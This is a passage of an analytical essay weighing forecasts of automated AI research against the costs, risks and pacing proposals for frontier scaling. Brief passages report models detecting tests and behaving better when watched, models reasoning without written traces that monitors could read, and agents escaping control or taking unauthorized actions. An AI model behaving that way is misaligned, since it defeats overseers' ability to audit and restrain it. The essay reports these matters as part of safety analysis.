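Slower growth in training compute might slow progress less than one would expect. Suppose the compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If growth in physical compute drops to twofold and efficiency is unaffected, effective compute still grows sixfold a year, about two thirds of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as Davidson has heard rumoured, the same drop would reduce the pace by less than a quarter.

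But efficiency growth would probably slow too, because research needs the same chips. If it also dropped from threefold to twofold, progress would run at about half the old pace. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how far AI labour could make up for this. With R&D compute held fixed, doubling the labour again raises the rate of progress by 46%, and multiplying it by ten raises the rate by a factor of 3.5. This estimate ignores ideas getting harder to find and assumes that labour can replace chips as easily at ten times the quantity as it can now.

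Davidson takes Anthropic's doubled pace as evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks, that more labour is nearly useless without more compute, but he doesn't think it rules out a bottleneck a little later. If progress also depends on scale-dependent methods, fixed compute would hold it back further. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, in compute or anything else, but it isn't confident and changed its view several times during the study. A 12-month outlook is also of limited use here because Anthropic has contracts for a great deal of new compute in that period and doesn't expect to go without it.

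### Pachocki, Patel and Erdil

In the nearest-term forecast, Jakub Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a very large number of new pretraining methods as soon as 2027, as it has with mathematical proofs. This assumes that pretraining mostly lacks ideas and that OpenAI's existing computers are large enough to test them.

The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because ideas in AI research can be much more expensive to test. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 cost about $200 each in tokens, and a proof checker can check a proof without training a model. Testing a pretraining method at 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about 8,000 times as much as one of those results and could take weeks. Pachocki's avalanche is most plausible for improvements that show up in small runs. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past gains in data were of this kind, since a researcher can filter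 the data one way, train a model and see whether it does better. An AI system could repeat that test thousands of times.

Dwarkesh Patel revised his AI forecast on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics. The first date falls within the period for which the labs have already ordered chips, so a later slowdown in compute growth would affect it little. The 2030 date requires either that compute keeps growing fast almost to the end of the decade or that automated researchers make up the difference. It also requires the gains to reach fields where experiments involve patients or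 factories and can't run faster on more chips.

Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, makes a bolder extrapolation from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He projects that Claude will lead most of it by mid-2027 and that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This kind of curve has no term for compute. It holds only if the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first and labs keep getting the chips to run the agents. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind their recent models, which gives some reason to doubt the first condition.

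Ege Erdil is much more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. A median that late is easiest to defend if compute, experiments and real-world data limit progress even when research labour is cheap. On that view, progress will slow around 2030 as compute growth slows, and much of the remaining work will take place in a decade when chips are improving at a more ordinary rate. If growth in physical compute slowed to 1.4 times a year, for example, the total would rise about 29-fold between 2030 and 2040, which is roughly what two years provide at the current rate of fivefold a year.

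These forecasts differ less about the next year than their dates suggest. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even without a feedback loop that keeps accelerating. Someone who shares Erdil's doubts about an explosion could accept that and expect a single burst of rapid progress, followed by a long period in which research goes only as fast as new chips allow.

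## Whether the goal justifies the costs and risks

Premise 5 is that high-level reasoning is worth its costs and risks. A forecast that AI will match the best experts by 2030 isn't enough to decide whether anyone should build it, and people who accept the same forecasts disagree completely about the premise.

### When an end justifies a means

A goal justifies a costly or dangerous method only if the method works, no less harmful method would, the benefit is in proportion to the harm, and the people who bear the risk have a say. Medical researchers have to meet all four conditions when they test a drug. They need evidence that it might work, the safest trial design that will answer their question, enough expected benefit to outweigh the side effects, and the volunteers' consent.

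There is fairly good evidence that more compute improves reasoning, since the models of late 2026 prove theorems that those of 2025 could not. The case that the extra compute is necessary is weaker, because better methods and data often give the same performance from a smaller training run, although finding them also takes compute. Premise 5 concerns proportion and consent.

The prospect of earning back what a lab spends can justify the spending to investors, but it may not justify the risks to everyone else. Shareholders can sell at any time and can't lose more than they paid for their shares. People who live next to a data centre, or whose savings depend on encryption that a model has learnt to break, get none of the profit and can't end their exposure by selling shares.

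Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October listed its decision to delay pretraining a new model by "more than a month" among the risks to investors. Five weeks later Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presented the same delay to the public as a safety measure. It can be both, but thezvi notes that Anthropic also told investors that Amodei's call for the industry to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

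### Cures, and abilities nobody has thought of

The most ambitious case for the benefits comes from Amodei (2026), who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year. If AI eventually lets doctors prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 5 million preventable deaths, which is a serious reason not to slow AI down.

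The estimate depends on how much models' reasoning speeds up the development of cures. Delaying training by a year delays cures by a year only if training is the bottleneck in medicine. A model may need only a few hours to produce a proof, but a drug trial takes years however well the model reasons. The evidence that models reason well is also much weaker in fields where no program can check their answers than in mathematics.

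Another argument for scaling compares it to a financial option, which is worth more when the future is uncertain because the holder can use it if things turn out well and let it lapse if they don't. This argument doesn't depend on any particular benefit. Pachocki can't name the abilities that the next drop in loss will bring, but nobody in 2020 could have listed GPT-4's uses either.

The comparison fails if labs can't contain a bad result, because uncertainty then doesn't add to the value of scaling. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports that three US government agencies and eight large technology companies issued statements on the danger of recent advances in codebreaking, and that the companies and the government urged a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Every organisation that uses the old methods has to pay to replace them, whether or not it wanted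 the new ability to exist. Deleting the model wouldn't undo this, because people who know that an attack is possible will look for it.

### "Others will build it anyway"

Many people at the labs accept that the technology is dangerous but keep building it because of competition. Anthropic argues in a February 2026 policy, quoted by Futurism, that if one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that Anthropic had promised in an earlier policy to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, and that it dropped the promise partly because competitors were pressing ahead.

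The argument has five premises of its own:

1. If this lab holds back, someone else will build an equally capable system about as soon.
2. The other developer would build or use it more dangerously.
3. The lab's own work doesn't speed its rivals up enough to cancel the advantage.
4. The lab will use its lead to make the technology safer.
5. No agreement or temporary pause would work better.

The claim that someone else would build AI capable of high-level reasoning just as soon is close to true if Anthropic stops alone, since OpenAI published its proof of VP ≠ VNP within hours of Anthropic's. The claim is much weaker if all the American labs stop. In *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't learn from American models, methods and data.

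The American labs' long-run lead depends on compute, and the top ones have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that this advantage alone puts them about 13 months ahead. If the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, each of the four doublings in that 16-fold advantage adds a little over three months. The American labs could then halve their compute and lose only about a quarter of that lead. Chinese labs might slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to copy.

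Premise 2 is plausible for some rivals, but it gives Anthropic and OpenAI little reason to race each other. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that in the summer of 2026, after safety incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several weeks. If a lab's closest competitor takes about the same precautions, beating it does little for safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly gives up premise 3. He accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, though he thinks a leading company can also pull others towards better safety practices. Anthropic's stated aim in redacting parts of METR's report was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab shortens the lead it says it needs when it gives its followers models to copy and proof of what works.

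The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a version of premise 4 in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, hold it back while they work on its safety, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that a nationalist who wants America to win would follow the same plan, since both think they are the good side and should accelerate. Outsiders can tell these motives apart only by what a lab does with its lead. Tech Trenches quotes one example in Anthropic's favour, a post in which Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

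The weakest premise is probably the fifth. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) describes a pause that one lab could start alone. The lab stops training more capable models, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if the other labs don't follow. If it sets a three-month limit, it can lose about three months at most. Irving concedes that a formal agreement to pause if others do may be harder to get, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

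Alexander also prefers a pause to racing. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he says his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

Politics is an obstacle to slowing AI development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind backed Amodei's September call to slow down, but President Trump then rejected it and the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook". A Fudan University analysis describes the call as part of a strategy to strengthen Anthropic's market position, and stresses that a slowdown would need well-resourced labs in different countries to act under the same conditions. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that no company or country can easily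 slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown.

Competition gives a lab some reason not to stop for years while its rivals continue. But this doesn't show that the goal is worth pursuing, because the same argument would apply to a technology that everyone involved thought was harmful.

### Who pays for the power and the debt

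How much data centres add to household electricity bills depends mostly on who pays for new lines and power stations. If a utility spends $3 billion to supply a new site and recovers it over 20 years from 2 million households, each pays $75 a year before interest. That charge disappears if the data centre pays instead, as Anthropic has promised to do for grid upgrades at its own sites. But the promise doesn't cover the higher wholesale price that all customers pay when demand grows faster than generation.

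People near data centre sites have had little say so far, and many are angry. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in August 2026 politicians were talking far more about data centres than about rogue AI agents, and says the two concerns have since merged into one movement.

The labs' total electricity use affects the climate more than any single training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the size of the 10²⁷ run worked out earlier, would use about 8.7 TWh on the same assumptions. At 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American average, it would emit 3.5 million tonnes. If OpenAI and Anthropic together reach 11 GW and use it all year, they will consume 96 TWh, about 2% of American electricity, and emit about 39 million tonnes a year at the same rate. The effect on the climate will depend on whether the new supply burns gas.

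Financial losses could also spread beyond the investors. Suppose a chip supplier invests in a lab that spends the money on the supplier's chips, and both companies have borrowed heavily. If demand for AI falls, the supplier loses a customer as well as the value of its investment, and the banks and pension funds that lent to either company may lose money too. Long contracts like Anthropic's, which require the lab to pay for much of its capacity even if it doesn't use it, would make such a fall more damaging. People whose pensions hold shares in AI companies could also lose money, because the share prices depend on future profits.

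The same money could pay for other things, including other uses of AI. At $2 per H100-hour, the 10²⁸ run would cost about $16 billion. The tokens behind each of OpenAI's ten mathematical results in August cost about $200, so $16 billion would pay for 80 million efforts of that size with an existing model. Nobody has 80 million good problems ready, and experts couldn't read that many answers. But a lab that says it wants scientific results should explain why it would rather train a larger model than use the current one on far more problems.

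### Control over abilities that nobody predicted

Pachocki, who expects the next leap in ability, also predicts in his OpenAI post that as loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, today's main methods of auditing alignment will work less well and models will more often detect that they are being tested. He thinks AI will also help with safety research, but not fast enough to keep up with pretraining at full speed.

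Kaplan's evidence on whether scale improves safety is mixed. According to ITHome, Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fall as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If those scores are accurate, scale may even help with safety. But Kaplan warns that larger models are also better at recognising tests, and may behave better when they do. He also accepts that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

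Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, thinks that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate people. The German F-News article *Anthropic bremst* presents his view alongside that of the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, AI showed early signs of abilities that matter for a lasting loss of control, but these were still insufficient at the time, and existing tests couldn't reliably show how stronger models would change this.

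An agent can escape control without having drives, so the risk remains even if LeCun is right about them, as he may well be. This can happen when an agent has a task and broad access to computers, and treats a restriction as one more obstacle to the task. Several incidents in 2026 happened in roughly this way. They did limited damage, partly because the agents' abilities were limited, but labs are using more compute to make agents more capable.

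If each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to find out what the current one can do. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

### The next tenfold increase in compute

To weigh these considerations against one another, suppose a lab has trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and is considering a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. The chip cost and emissions below follow from the estimates above, and all the other values are invented.

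- The run costs $16 billion. At $200 a tonne, its emissions add $0.7 billion.
- It has a 30% chance of producing a qualitatively new ability that is worth $100 billion a year to the world.
- Without the run, better methods would deliver the same ability two years later. The run is therefore worth 30% of $200 billion, or $60 billion.
- A catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year.

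Before counting the risk, the run is worth about $43 billion more than it costs. If the lab spent a year on safety first, the ability would arrive only one year early, and the net benefit would fall to about $13 billion. Suppose that work removes 90% of the added risk.

| Chance of catastrophe that the run adds | Run now | Run after a year of safety work | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | +$23 billion | +$11 billion | Run now |
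| 0.1% | −$57 billion | +$3 billion | Wait |
| 1% | −$957 billion | −$87 billion | Don't run |

The result depends mostly on the added risk. Halving the price of the chips would improve it by $8 billion, and doubling the chance of a new ability would improve it by $60 billion, but raising the added risk from 0.02% to 1% would make it $980 billion worse. Running now is better than not running at all only if the added risk is below about one in 2,300, and no one can measure a probability that small for a kind of system that has never existed.

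A supporter could object that $100 billion a year is far too low a value for an ability that cures diseases. If the ability saved 5 million lives a year and each life were valued at $1 million, two years of it would be worth $10 trillion, and the run would be worthwhile if it added less than about a 3% risk. But at the same value per life, a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would cost $8,000 trillion, which brings the limit back down to 0.04%.

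The table also shows why a lab and the public can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the lab is worth $1 trillion and would collect half of the value. At an added risk of 0.1%, it expects $30 billion in income and pays $16 billion for the run. Its expected loss from a catastrophe is $1 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. The lab therefore expects to gain $13 billion, even though the world as a whole has an expected loss of $57 billion.

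If a rival will make the same run a month later, this lab's run adds little danger, but it also brings the ability forward by only a month. That month is worth $2.5 billion, much less than the chips cost. A lab that discounts the risk because others will build the model anyway should discount the benefit too. To justify the run, it would have to show that getting there first makes the outcome safer.

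### Scaling at a controlled pace

Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei all hold some version of the middle row, in which scaling is acceptable as long as safety work keeps up. The table leaves out one benefit of delay, which is that people may use the time to learn which row applies. But a delay helps only if someone does the work needed to find out and the delay is long enough to make a difference.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit on loss and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. According to PYMNTS, he did not specify the limit or a date. Because a lab can forecast loss from small runs, a limit could apply before the lab builds the dangerous model. A limit on loss would also cover improvements in method, which a limit on FLOP would miss.

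Kaplan welcomes the proposed loss-based limit but has three objections, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning (RL), so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, labs could change their training to make the measured loss worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Third, a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more RL, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that faulty RL environments helped cause some recent incidents.

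A second limit on the finished model would address much of this. GPT-4.5 fails a loss limit of 0.89, but o3 passes it. If there were also a limit of 145 on Anthropic's capability index, o3 would fail too, and a lab would gain nothing by moving its effort from pretraining to RL. Kaplan's similar proposal would combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitors, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. The remaining weakness is that a lab can measure a finished model only after training it.

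Amodei announced the most concrete steps on 30 November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research runs continue. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

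The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
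| 60 to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining has a much smaller effect. In the group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it has learnt in January. This fits the earlier evidence that research programmes matter more to progress than the final runs do.

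The estimate also weakens the common objection that slowing down would delay cures. If six weeks without a large training run delay dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, they probably don't delay cures by much more. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the next model's alignment and protect it against theft, so the delay could be worthwhile even if it hardly slowed progress. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it was worthwhile because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough.

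Limiting the research itself would gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the example of a lab that cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute and uses 51% to serve customers. The lab would keep its revenue and its chips. Companies would log each job's user, model and GPU-hours, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen accept that determined companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but argue that extra checks could hold the error to about 6%. If they are right, outsiders could tell whether compute was used for research or for serving customers, even on a shared pool of chips.

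A cut from 66% to 20% would shrink the American labs' lead by five to six months if China didn't slow down at all, based on the estimate of about three months per doubling of compute. That is most of the current gap as measured by public releases. A cut that large would therefore be much easier to defend with China's agreement, though a smaller one might not need it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits without saying who would enforce them. They want to cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the cap as safety methods improve. They also want people and public institutions to decide which risks are acceptable. UA.News notes that their proposal gives government no role and sets no penalty for companies that break the rules. Without either, companies would still decide for everyone else, which would not meet the condition that people who bear the risk should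 have a say.

### The case for stopping

Others think even a much slower pace is too fast. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, for whom braking from 90 km/h to 50 isn't enough. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days for each would delay that outcome by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

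His conclusion follows easily if the added risk is 1% or more, as in the bottom row of the table. It is harder to defend if one company's stopping causes little delay, since the company may then do more good by influencing the others than by stopping. People who want a lab to stop even if the others continue answer that stopping is itself a form of influence. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that a company or employee who quits should also tell everyone else to stop, and that the public pays attention to people who do so.

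Lifland and his colleagues propose pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government were determined to race anyway, the American labs would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. They think making the risk very small will take many years, longer than the American lead could last without an agreement.

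Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. Whether a pause is feasible depends on how long it lasts. Anthropic's pause in the summer was only partial, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before returning. So labs can organise a short pause. A pause of several years would be harder, because labs would have investors to repay and rivals still at work.

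The benefits and the fear of authoritarian states are reasons for haste only if safe development is possible. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it is possible or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, Anthropic keeps building because of competition; otherwise, Amodei has to justify the risk by the benefits alone.
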